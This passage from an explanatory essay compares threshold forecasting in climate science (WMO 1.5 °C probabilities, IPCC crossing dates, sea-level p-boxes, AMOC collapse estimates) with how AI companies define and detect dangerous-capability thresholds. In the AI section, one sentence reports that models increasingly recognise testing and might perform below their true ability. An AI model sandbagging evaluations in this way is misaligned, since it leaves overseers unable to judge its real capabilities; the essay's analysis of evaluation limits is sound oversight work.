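Only part of this rise is due to warming. When the probability doubled in 2021, WMO explained that the main cause was a better dataset for the preindustrial baseline. The Met Office's 2018 and 2019 forecasts had treated 1981–2010 as 0.61 °C warmer than 1850–1900. Hermanson and colleagues used 0.68 °C for the 2021 forecast, which gave a 40% chance of a year above 1.5 °C. They noted that the value could lie anywhere from 0.61 to 0.75 °C depending on the dataset. The chance would have been about 25% with the old value of 0.61 °C and 65% with 0.75 °C.

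WMO has not divided the whole rise into its causes, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If the forecast for the warmest of the five years follows a normal distribution, the 0.14 °C baseline shift that moves the probability from 25% to 65% implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 °C. Raising the probability from 10% to 91% then requires the forecast to rise by about 0.35 °C.

| Cause | Approximate contribution |
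|---|---|
| New baseline dataset | 0.07 °C |
| Five-year window moving nine years later, with warming of 0.2 °C per decade | 0.18 °C |
| Everything else | 0.10 °C |

On this estimate, about half of the rise comes from the moving window. Each new forecast drops the earliest year and adds a later one, which is warmer on average because the planet is warming. The last row includes warming beyond the steady trend, such as the exceptional heat of 2023 and 2024, and changes in the models and participating institutes. The published figures can't separate these effects.

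The same arithmetic may explain the conflicting figures for 2017–2021. Adding 0.07 °C to the baseline would raise the original 10% to about 23%, so WMO may have recalculated the old forecast with the new dataset before giving 20% in 2024. If so, the 20% replaced the figure published at the time, and scoring old forecasts requires the original figures.

### How forecasters check their record

Forecasters can test their models on the past by making retrospective forecasts, called hindcasts. They start a model from the conditions observed in, say, late 1975, let it predict the next five years, and compare the result with what happened. Smith and colleagues collected hindcasts from nine forecasting systems, most of them going back to about 1960. Starting from observations reduced the typical error in global temperature in all five years of the forecast, and the reduction was statistically significant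 in the first four.

They also checked whether the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. No year had yet passed 1.5 °C, so they tested the forecasts on rises of 0.25 to 0.45 °C above the temperature of the year before each forecast began. Passing 1.5 °C would have required a rise of 0.36 °C from the 2016 level, which is within that range. The stated probabilities roughly matched how often these rises occurred. Events given a 30% to 40% chance may have happened slightly less often than that, but there were too few cases to be sure. AI forecasters face the same problem and could try testing their forecasts on lower levels of ability that AI systems have already passed.

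Hindcasts can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the people who built it know how the past turned out. Hermanson and colleagues consider real forecasts the strongest test, but forecasters have made them only since the early 2000s. Hermanson's team checked a forecast made in late 2015 for 2016–2020. It correctly predicted a very warm Arctic and a cool patch in the northern North Atlantic, but many of the predicted changes were too small, and the poles warmed more than expected. The Met Office found similar errors when it checked its forecasts from late 2012 and late 2013. Temperatures were mostly within the predicted range, but several ocean regions were warmer than forecast.

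These checks mostly assess maps. The WMO Lead Centre for Annual-to-Decadal Climate Prediction also regularly publishes skill scores, including one that measures how well the forecasts separate above-average from below-average conditions. That score would stay the same if the forecasters halved every probability, so it can't show whether 91% is too high.

The Brier score can test the probabilities directly. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome:

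Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

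Five of the forecast periods are over, so their published probabilities make a small example. The first year above 1.5 °C was 2024.

| Period | Stated probability | Year above 1.5 °C? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |
| 2018–2022 | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |
| 2019–2023 | 0.10 | no | 0.01 |
| 2020–2024 | 0.20 | yes | 0.64 |
| 2021–2025 | 0.40 | yes | 0.36 |

The average score is 0.21, a little better than always answering 50%. But the periods overlap, and one hot year decided both of the "yes" outcomes. WMO's estimate for 2024 is 1.55 °C, give or take 0.13 °C, so even the outcome is slightly uncertain. If 2024 had been 1.49 °C, all five answers would have been "no" and the average score would have been an excellent 0.05. Ten years of annual forecasts have produced too little independent evidence to judge their calibration.

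The three forecasts from 2022 to 2024 have also come true already, because their periods include 2024. Adding them now would lower the average to 0.18, but it is fairer to wait until each period ends. A forecast can be settled early only if the event happens, since ruling it out takes the full five years. Scoring forecasts as soon as they are settled would therefore count "yes" outcomes before any "no" outcomes from the same years could be included.

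### Why the IPCC's crossing date moved

The IPCC looks at longer periods. In its 2021 assessment, it judged for each emissions scenario whether average warming over 2021–2040 would exceed 1.5 °C. Averaging over 20 years removes most of the natural swings that WMO's forecasters try to predict. It also gives the IPCC far fewer chances than WMO to compare a forecast with the outcome and correct it.

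In its 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming, the IPCC estimated that warming was likely to reach that level between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.0 °C by 2017 and was adding about 0.2 °C per decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.5 °C would take 25 years, until about 2042. The range of dates came from uncertainty about both the level and the rate of warming. In 2021, the IPCC's central estimate was the early 2030s.

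Part of the apparent change over those three years comes from comparing a range with a central estimate, but readers could easily take all of it as a sharp deterioration in the climate. The middle of the 2018 range was 2041, so the actual revision was about ten years. The IPCC attributed it to two causes of roughly equal size.

The first was a higher estimate of past warming. New datasets and better methods had added about 0.1 °C to the estimated warming since 1850–1900. At 0.2 °C per decade, that moves the estimated crossing five years earlier, even though the planet is no warmer than before. The second was a change in the IPCC's forecasting method. In 2018 it assumed warming would continue at its current rate. In 2021 it instead used projections under emissions scenarios, most of which showed warming speeding up over the next two decades.

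New warming explains little of the revision. Between the two reports, the planet warmed at about the rate the IPCC had already assumed, which it confirmed in 2021. Warming at the expected rate doesn't change the forecast crossing date, which should move only if the data are unexpected or the method changes.

### The Copernicus trend monitor

The Copernicus Climate Change Service, which monitors the climate for the European Union, has a trend monitor that gives a single month and year when global warming would reach 1.5 °C if the recent trend continued. It fits a straight line to the last 30 years of global temperatures and extends the line to 1.5 °C. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, this method gave a date of about 2045. By early 2026, it gave a date around the end of this decade.

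The method is appealing because anyone can understand and repeat it, but the date it gives is very sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line rises by 0.25 °C per decade, it reaches 1.5 °C in four years from a starting level of 1.40 °C. It takes six years from 1.35 °C and eight from 1.30 °C, which is Climate Action Tracker's estimate for 2024. A few hot years at the end of the record bring the date closer by raising both the level and the slope of the line.

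The result is a point forecast under one scenario, in which the present trend continues. The monitor gives no probability that the crossing will come before or after the forecast date. The forecast looks more precise than the IPCC's "early 2030s" because it names a month, but it rests on less evidence about the future.

### Confirmation comes late

The Paris Agreement never defined what it means to exceed 1.5 °C. Smith and colleagues mention one interpretation based on 30-year averages. The IPCC uses 20-year averages and dates the crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average is above 1.5 °C. This works well as a resolution rule because one El Niño can't trigger it, but it is slow. If 2021–2040 turns out to be the first such period, the crossing date is around the end of 2030, and nobody can confirm it from observations until 2041. With warming of 0.2 °C per decade, the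 planet would by then be about 1.7 °C above preindustrial levels.

In 2023 Richard Betts of the Met Office and colleagues proposed a faster method in *Nature*. It combines the last ten years of observations with forecasts or projections for the next ten to give a 20-year average centred on the present. This put warming in 2022 at about 1.26 °C.

WMO now publishes a similar figure. In 2025 it predicted that warming would average 1.44 °C over 2015–2034, with a 90% range of 1.22 to 1.54 °C. If the upper half of that range follows a normal distribution, there was about a one-in-six chance that the average would exceed 1.5 °C. An average above 1.5 °C would mean that the long-term crossing had already happened by the start of 2025, the midpoint of the period. Other methods estimate that long-term warming in 2024 was 1.34 to 1.41 °C.

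The faster answer is less certain because half of the average is a forecast. A volcanic eruption or unexpectedly fast emissions cuts could make the next ten years cooler than forecast, and scientists would then have to withdraw their announcement that the threshold had been crossed. An early answer that is probably right may still be more useful to a government that needs time to prepare than a certain answer ten years later.

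### What one year above 1.5 °C implies

Two papers from 2025 look for an early sign of the long-term crossing in short periods of heat. In *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within*, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler examined when the first year above 1.5 °C occurs in climate models. Without very stringent emissions cuts, that year falls within the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C. They explain that this is because the planet is warming so fast that a single year is very unlikely to be hotter than the average of the coming decades.

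This finding gives only a latest likely date for the crossing, because the crossing date is the middle of the 20-year period and 2024 could fall anywhere in that period. If 2024 is the first year, the period ends in 2043 and the crossing comes around the end of 2033. If 2024 falls later in the period, the crossing comes earlier or has already happened. The latest likely date agrees well with the IPCC's estimate of the early 2030s.

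The climate scientist Alex Cannon reached a stronger conclusion in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach* (2025), that the long-term crossing of 1.5 °C may already have happened. June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at or above 1.5 °C, and in climate simulations the long-term crossing usually comes well before such a run of hot months. Insurance Journal (2025) summarised the two papers' odds that the world is now inside the 20-year period as between "likely" and "virtually certain".

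Cannon's result is hard to reconcile with direct estimates of long-term warming, most of which are still below 1.5 °C. Those estimates could be too low, since WMO gives a 90% range of 1.1 to 1.7 °C for them. But *We're about to reach the Paris Agreement limit if we haven't already*, in Eos, notes that both 2023 and 2024 were hotter than scientists had expected. If an unusual natural swing caused part of that heat, the twelve hot months could have come earlier than they usually do in the models, and the long-term crossing may not have happened yet. The direct estimates deserve more weight for now because they use many years of temperatures rather than one exceptional run. If the crossing did happen in 2024, observations will not confirm it until about 2034.

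## What do climate scientists report when they lack a trusted model?

When climate scientists have no model they trust, they often report a range of probabilities, or publish each model's results separately and state how good the evidence is. Sometimes they describe a possible outcome without giving it a probability. They rarely need to do this for global temperature, because emulators, complex models and observations largely agree. Two harder questions are how fast ice sheets will raise sea level and whether the Atlantic's main system of currents will collapse. AI forecasting is more like these two cases than like temperature, because it also lacks a stable response model.

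### Why experts disagree about ice sheets

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. Warmer air and water can destroy the shelves. One much-debated idea, marine ice-cliff instability, is that losing a shelf would expose a cliff of ice too tall to bear its own weight. The cliff would collapse and expose another behind it, and the ice sheet would retreat quickly.

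In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) compare projections of sea-level rise by 2300 under very high emissions. The only Antarctic model the IPCC used that includes ice-cliff instability leads to a rise of 9.5–16.2 m, while the other methods give 1.7–6.3 m. Averaging the midpoints of the two ranges would give about 8.4 m, which is outside both.

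Kopp and colleagues call this situation ambiguity. Reasonable analysts derive different probability distributions from the same facts and can't agree on how much weight each deserves. Running one model more times gives a better measure of ordinary uncertainty, which is the spread within a single distribution, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity, because the analysts disagree about which model to run.

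### Confidence and likelihood

Since its Fifth Assessment, the IPCC has formally used two scales. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence reflects the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind a statement, and how far experts agree. It has five levels, from very low to very high. For example, we can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone might also give each of two boxers they have never heard of a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence.

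Earlier IPCC reports confused not knowing a probability with the probability being low. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that a lack of knowledge about West Antarctica limited its ability to quantify the risk, then in the next sentence called the likelihood "low" that the ice sheet's collapse would cause a major rise in sea level by 2100. In 2001 it called a major loss of grounded ice this century "very unlikely". Nobody had good evidence for such a low probability, only models that didn't produce a collapse.

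By 2007 researchers had observed changes in the ice that their models couldn't explain, and the IPCC declined to give a best estimate or a likely range for sea level. In 2013 it gave a likely range again. It added, with medium confidence, that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet would raise the sea by no more than several tenths of a metre beyond that range this century. In 2021 it wrote that poorly understood ice-sheet processes could add more than a metre by 2100 if emissions are high, but that it could not robustly quantify how likely this was.

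### Four distributions and a box around them

For the 2021 report, the IPCC's sea-level team built four probability distributions for 2100, each with a different treatment of the ice sheets. Two came from projects that combine many ice-sheet models. One used the Antarctic model that includes ice-cliff instability. The fourth used structured expert judgement, in which researchers question specialists through a formal procedure and turn their answers into probabilities.

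The team then drew bounds around the distributions. Statisticians call these bounds a probability box, or p-box. In an invented example, method A gives a 5% chance of more than 1 m of sea-level rise and method B gives 20%. At 1 m the box runs from 5% to 20%, and its width there shows how far the methods disagree. The box also gives a range for the rise itself. If the middle 66% of A's distribution runs from 0.4 to 0.8 m and B's from 0.5 to 1.1 m, the combined range is 0.4 to 1.1 m. Under each method, the true value has at least a 66% chance of falling in that range.

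The IPCC published a medium-confidence box that covers only the two many-model projects and a low-confidence box that covers all four distributions. The IPCC therefore didn't have to choose weights for the methods, but this doesn't protect against a process that all four methods omit. The low-confidence box exists only for a low and a very high emissions scenario, because researchers had not done the work for the range in between, which is where current policies lead.

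The same report charts when the sea would pass levels from 0.5 to 2.0 m under each scenario. It gives medium-confidence dates for every scenario and low-confidence dates for two of them. Kopp and colleagues note that the main question for the lower levels is when the sea will pass them, since it will almost certainly do so eventually.

### The chance of more than a metre

In 2022, US government agencies turned the IPCC's boxes into exceedance probabilities in *Global and Regional Sea Level Rise Scenarios for the United States*, a report from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and weather. Each probability is the chance that global sea level in 2100 will be more than a stated height above its 2005 level. Warming is the average for 2081–2100 compared with 1850–1900.

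| Condition | More than 1.0 m | More than 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C of warming | 2% | under 1% |
| 3 °C | 5% | under 1% |
| 4 °C | 10% | 1% |
| 5 °C | 23% | 2% |
| Low emissions, with low-confidence ice processes | 7% | 1% |
| Very high emissions, with low-confidence ice processes | 49% | 20% |

The 5 °C row is the closest match to very high emissions. The last row adds the disputed ice processes, and its chance of more than a metre of sea-level rise is 49%, compared with 23% in the 5 °C row. The chance of more than 1.5 m is ten times as high. These processes make much less difference with low emissions.

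These percentages are imprecise probabilities, which represent a range because the evidence doesn't support a single number. According to a note under NOAA's table, a figure below 50% means that every method gives a chance of *at most* that figure, and a figure above 50% means that every method gives *at least* that figure. So the 49% is an upper bound, and the 82% chance that NOAA gives for more than 0.5 m at 3 °C is a lower bound. A reader who skips the note will take both for best estimates. Even a careful reader learns only one end of each range and can't tell whether the most optimistic method gives 40% or 5% where the table shows 49%.

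### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth, which keeps western Europe mild. Fresh water makes surface water in the North Atlantic lighter and less able to sink, so a large enough inflow from rain and melting ice could shut the circulation down. In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC called a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence.

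Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used observations to reach a far more alarming estimate. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) reports their central estimate for the collapse as 2057, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. A later text of the 2023 paper gives the range as 2037 to 2109. The journal has published an author correction, which may explain the change.

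Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperature in the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming, then looked for signs that the circulation was losing stability. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and each month's value stays closer to the previous month's.

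To estimate a date from these signs, they assumed a standard equation for tipping, in which the system tips when a control parameter λ rises from below zero to zero. The strength with which the system returns to normal is proportional to √|λ|, and the variance of its fluctuations is inversely proportional to that strength. They also assumed that λ started rising at some point in the past and has approached zero at a steady rate since.

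In their best fit, tipping comes 133 years after the start, so tipping in 2057 implies a start in 1924. By 2020, 96 of the 133 years had passed and 28% of the distance to tipping remained. The restoring strength would have fallen to √0.28, or 53% of its original value, and the variance would have grown to 1.9 times its original size. In this simplified version, which uses only the variance, one can also calculate the tipping date from an observed increase. If the variance grew by a factor r between 1924 and 2020, tipping comes 96/(1 − 1/r²) years after 1924.

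| Variance in 2020 compared with 1924 | Year of tipping |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2038 |
| 1.9 times | 2057 |
| 1.5 times | 2097 |
| 1.2 times | 2238 |
| no change | never |

The Ditlevsens' own method fits the average, the variance and the month-to-month similarity together, so it doesn't depend on the variance alone. But the table shows why a modest error in measuring past fluctuations can move the predicted date by decades or centuries.

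### The objections to the date

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* that a predicted tipping date depends on uncertain assumptions about the mechanism, the proxy and the data.

Ben-Yami and colleagues tested the Ditlevsens' method on simulated data from a system that cannot tip, and it gave a tipping date every time because it assumes that a tipping point lies ahead. The test was demanding, since the data contained a trend and increasingly persistent noise, which both look like an approach to tipping. When they simulated a system that satisfied the assumptions, the method beat the two alternatives they tried. But the standard equation is valid only close to the tipping point, and nobody knows whether the AMOC is close. The assumption of a steady approach to tipping is also doubtful. The Ditlevsens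 pointed out that the logarithm of atmospheric CO2 has risen roughly linearly, but according to Ben-Yami and colleagues it would keep doing so only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

The proxy is an imperfect measure of the AMOC because the relationship between the two has changed over time, and changes in the atmosphere also affect temperature in that part of the ocean. The subpolar currents might also have their own tipping point, in which case the warning signs could be of that tipping point rather than the AMOC's.

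The data may be the most damaging problem. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so researchers who compile temperature datasets have to fill large gaps. In the dataset the Ditlevsens used, the gap filling smooths out early fluctuations, so at least part of the later growth in variance is artificial. Of the datasets examined, it was the only one in which variance increased over the whole period. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the Ditlevsens' method to the same proxy from other datasets and got tipping dates from the 2000s to the 3000s. When they included other proxies, the latest dates were after the year 4700, and some versions of the data gave no tipping.

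This is a convincing case against the date, but it doesn't show that the AMOC is safe. Ben-Yami and colleagues still think the observations show a loss of stability, which is a claim about the past and needs fewer assumptions than a forecast. Three of them also co-wrote *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025), whose title describes tipping as approaching but gives no date.

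The closest thing to a reply is a conference abstract, *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse*, which describes a way to extract the signal that several proxies share. This would help with the choice of proxy, but a forecast based on the combined proxy would still depend on the assumption that a tipping point is coming.

### What newer models add

*Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* uses a different method and gives an exceedance probability, a 59% chance (±17 percentage points) of collapse before 2050. In a collapse simulated by a complex climate model, the best warning came from the saltiness of the water near the Atlantic's southern edge, so the method looks for the same warning in data based on observations. The 17 points don't cover the possibility that the real ocean behaves differently from that one model. The IPCC's "very unlikely" means at most a 10%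 chance by 2100, so the two assessments differ by much more than the stated error.

Other simulations give some support to each side. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, reported the first collapse in the Community Earth System Model, a complex climate model. They found that the usual statistical warning signs before the collapse depended on which years they analysed. In a detailed ocean simulation described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse of the AMOC* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show that the real Gulf Stream has drifted north since 1993, though it hasn't made such a jump. On the other side, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future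 Atlantic overturning changes*, a 2026 model study, notes that none of the complex models in the IPCC's last assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century. The IPCC nevertheless lowered its confidence in that result, which it had rated "high" in earlier assessments.

The AMOC may not have a fixed temperature at which it collapses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (2026) reports that Utrecht University researchers think the speed of warming could decide the outcome. If so, the chance of collapse at 3 °C depends on how fast the world gets there, and a forecaster would have to state that speed too.

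In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the evidence. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* that participants broadly agreed the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, but disagreed about whether it has already weakened, whether North Atlantic temperatures are a reliable proxy, and whether realistic warming can make it tip. Participants also judged statistical early warnings "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms. The organisers caution that simulations that force a collapse by adding fresh water, such as van Westen and Dijkstra's, may involve a different mechanism from a collapse caused by CO2.

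### Asking experts for a range

When models can't give a probability, researchers can ask experts for one. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) let each expert answer with a range of probabilities. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 scientists filled in a computer questionnaire about possible tipping points, and 43 of them gave probabilities. The main results cover five events: collapse of the AMOC, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions.

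The questionnaire defined each event by its final state. An AMOC collapse, for example, meant that deep mixing in the Labrador Sea stopped permanently and the flow of deep water over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland fell by at least 80%. Ice sheets can take many centuries to melt, so experts gave the probability of *triggering* each event, meaning that it starts or becomes inevitable. They gave a probability for each of three bands of warming up to 2200, relative to 2000: below 2 °C, 2–4 °C and above 4 °C.

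The questionnaire led experts to their answers in steps to discourage overconfidence. They first decided whether triggering was more or less probable than not triggering. Next they ruled out verbal labels, such as "very unlikely", that didn't fit their beliefs. They then gave a lower and an upper probability, which the software checked for consistency. They could revise their answers later.

Betting gives these bounds a precise meaning. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the event happens. An expert with a range of 0.2 to 0.6 would buy the ticket for up to 20 cents and sell it for 60 cents or more, but wouldn't trade at any price in between. An expert with a single probability of 0.4 would buy below 40 cents and sell above 40 cents. Averaging the first expert's range to 0.4 would hide how little they know.

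A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, and some covered nearly all of it. The experts also disagreed with one another. On Greenland, some gave 0.9 as the upper bound on the probability of melting even with low warming, while one thought that people could probably still avoid it in 2200 however warm the planet became. But nearly every expert gave higher probabilities for more warming. The share of answers with a lower bound of zero fell from 71% for low warming to 33% for medium and 10% for high.

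Kriegler and colleagues then combined the best-qualified experts' answers into a lower bound on the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. They calculated the bound once with equal weights and once with whichever weights made it lowest, letting each expert's weight range from zero to twice the equal share.

| Warming since 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, varying weights |
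|---|---|---|
| below 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| above 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were close to 1 in every case but one, so they provide almost no information. The lower bounds show that, even on the most cautious reading, these experts didn't consider a tipping point a remote possibility if warming exceeds 2 °C. The scientists had volunteered, and those who worry about tipping points may have been more willing to take part. Nine of the 52 gave no probabilities, so the bounds can't reflect their views. The answers are also 20 years old.

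### What the reader pays

These ways of reporting are all more honest than a single unsupported number, but they demand more of the reader, and caveats tend to get lost when others use the figures. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional sea-level assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. The IPCC's sea-level team had meant its "likely" range to have about a 66% chance of containing the true value. Four of the assessments treated the chance as 90% and one as 66–100%, so none used the meaning the team intended. Four made some allowance for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one cited the IPCC's medium-confidence warning as the reason.

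Because of that experience, the IPCC printed low-confidence numbers next to the medium-confidence ones in its 2021 tables. Maryland, by contrast, had kept its less certain projections out of its main table because it worried that readers would give both sets equal weight. Kopp and several co-authors worked on the IPCC's sea-level chapters, so they are partly judging their own solution, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether it works.

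Reporting each model's results separately shows exactly where the models disagree, but it leaves someone else to choose between them. Without guidance, readers can pick whichever model suits them. California issued state guidance that directed planners with little aversion to risk to use the 83rd percentile of the main projections, and those with an extreme aversion to use a separate worst case that had no probability.

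A range of probabilities settles a decision only if every value in it favors the same choice. In the earlier cost-loss example, building a safeguard was worthwhile if the chance of a crossing was above 15%. A range of 16% to 100% therefore justifies building it, but with a range of 5% to 25% the decision maker needs a further rule, such as preparing for the upper end. Ranges are also harder to check afterwards, because the Brier score needs a single probability and a forecast of "0 to 100%" can never be wrong.

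Readers can most easily ignore an outcome that has no number. The IPCC left future rapid changes in ice flow out of its 2007 table of sea-level projections and noted the omission in a column heading. Kopp and colleagues think some users may have planned for the printed figures alone. The United Kingdom did better. In 2009 it used the IPCC's warning as one reference point for its own high-end scenario, which was for contingency planning and monitoring. But it is hard to say when to change such a scenario. In 2017 US agencies included an extreme scenario of 2.5 m of global sea-level rise by 2100. They published probabilities of exceeding their scenarios under different emissions, but they chose this one because they judged it the limit of what was physically plausible. NOAA's 2022 report dropped it because newer science made it "less plausible", a phrase with no fixed probability.

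## How do we know when an AI system has crossed a dangerous capability threshold?

The public usually finds out only when the company that built the system announces it, and the company is often unsure itself. Climate scientists disagree about how fast the sea will rise, but they can measure how high it is. Nobody can measure an AI system's ability to help a novice make a weapon as directly. Companies estimate that ability from tests and expert opinion, then compare the estimate with a threshold that they defined and can change.

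### The current definitions

OpenAI has two capability levels for each kind of risk. A model at the High level could worsen existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), OpenAI promises not to deploy models at either level until it has built sufficient safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still testing for High and Critical capabilities in November 2026.

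Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is at version 3.4, from July 2026. For Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the table draws on the September 2025 wording, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares with the other two. All entries are paraphrases.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | No threshold since February 2026 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
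| Biological and chemical | High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without human help | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Upper: replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Helps actors with low to medium resources |
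| AI research | Produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months | Could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI probably causes progress to double | Speeds up AI development so that progress is substantially faster than in the past |

OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by how much extra harm would result. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's second test for AI research concerns the pace of progress across all its models, so no single model has to pass it. A forecast that AI will cross "the cyber threshold" by 2028 is unclear unless it names the company and the level.

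### Crossings that a company cannot rule out

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having reached its High biological threshold as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices the help described in that threshold. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, after its tests failed to rule out that the model had reached the lower biological threshold.

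The precaution makes sense when a missed crossing would do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard. With the 15% cut-off from the earlier cost-loss example, a company would act on a 20% chance that its model already had the dangerous ability. If its probabilities were calibrated, only one in five models given that chance would have the ability. A forecaster should therefore assign a higher probability to a company *declaring* a crossing by a certain date than to a crossing having happened by then, at least if the company's tests rarely miss a real one.

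Tests may sometimes miss a crossed threshold. AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and Anterola and colleagues warn that a model might then perform below its true ability.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, made a precautionary declaration that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then unreleased model. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

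Suppose someone had forecast the chance that an OpenAI model would cross this threshold by 31 August 2026. The answer is yes if "cannot rule out" counts as a crossing, but no if OpenAI has to state its belief by the deadline. If the question is when Astra first had the ability, the September finding probably makes the answer yes, because the August tests had already shown strong performance. The forecaster's Brier score would therefore depend on how someone later read the question.

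A crossing can also have effects well before the public can use the model, as Astra shows. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because of the possible crossing. OpenAI announced its conclusion about Astra the day after reaching it, but Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from acting against its developers' intentions. That determination may come long after the model gains the ability.

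### Weak evidence on biological risk

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that companies have no useful record to compare a model with. They can instead use controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people. Anthropic's trials with experts measured this help as a ratio, which was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the limit of 2 that the company had set in advance. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that the ratios were published without confidence intervals. We therefore can't tell from a difference of 0.03 whether Opus 4.5 was really below the limit.

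Models already score close to the maximum on some tests of written knowledge, but an attacker would need more than written knowledge. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole process, leaves room for higher scores and has been validated across the field, so they declined to set a numerical biological threshold. They did estimate expected harm for cyber risk, because there are records of real attacks, but they chose many of the inputs to that estimate themselves for illustration.

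### Definitions that change

Even perfect tests would not show whether a model had crossed a threshold if the threshold's definition was unclear. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its lower biological threshold. The upper threshold, read literally, already applied to Opus 4.7 and many other models, because they gave "significant help" to people trying to produce new weapons. Anthropic thought this literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind and expected to revise the wording.

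The definition of the upper threshold changed in May. A model now meets it only if it could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is much harder than giving significant help. A forecaster who had predicted that a model would cross the threshold could have been right in April, on a literal reading of the old definition, and wrong in June, even though no model had changed.

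AI companies sometimes drop or downgrade thresholds. Anthropic listed destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger in its May 2025 policy but acknowledged that the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without defining the threshold. In 2024, it had downgraded its threshold for AI that can copy itself and survive without human help to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it under other policies.

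Anthropic's AI research threshold has changed most often. An early 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Twice as much research effort need not produce twice as much progress. In the company's example, a year of better algorithms and more computing power has the effect of a ninefold increase in scale, so doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

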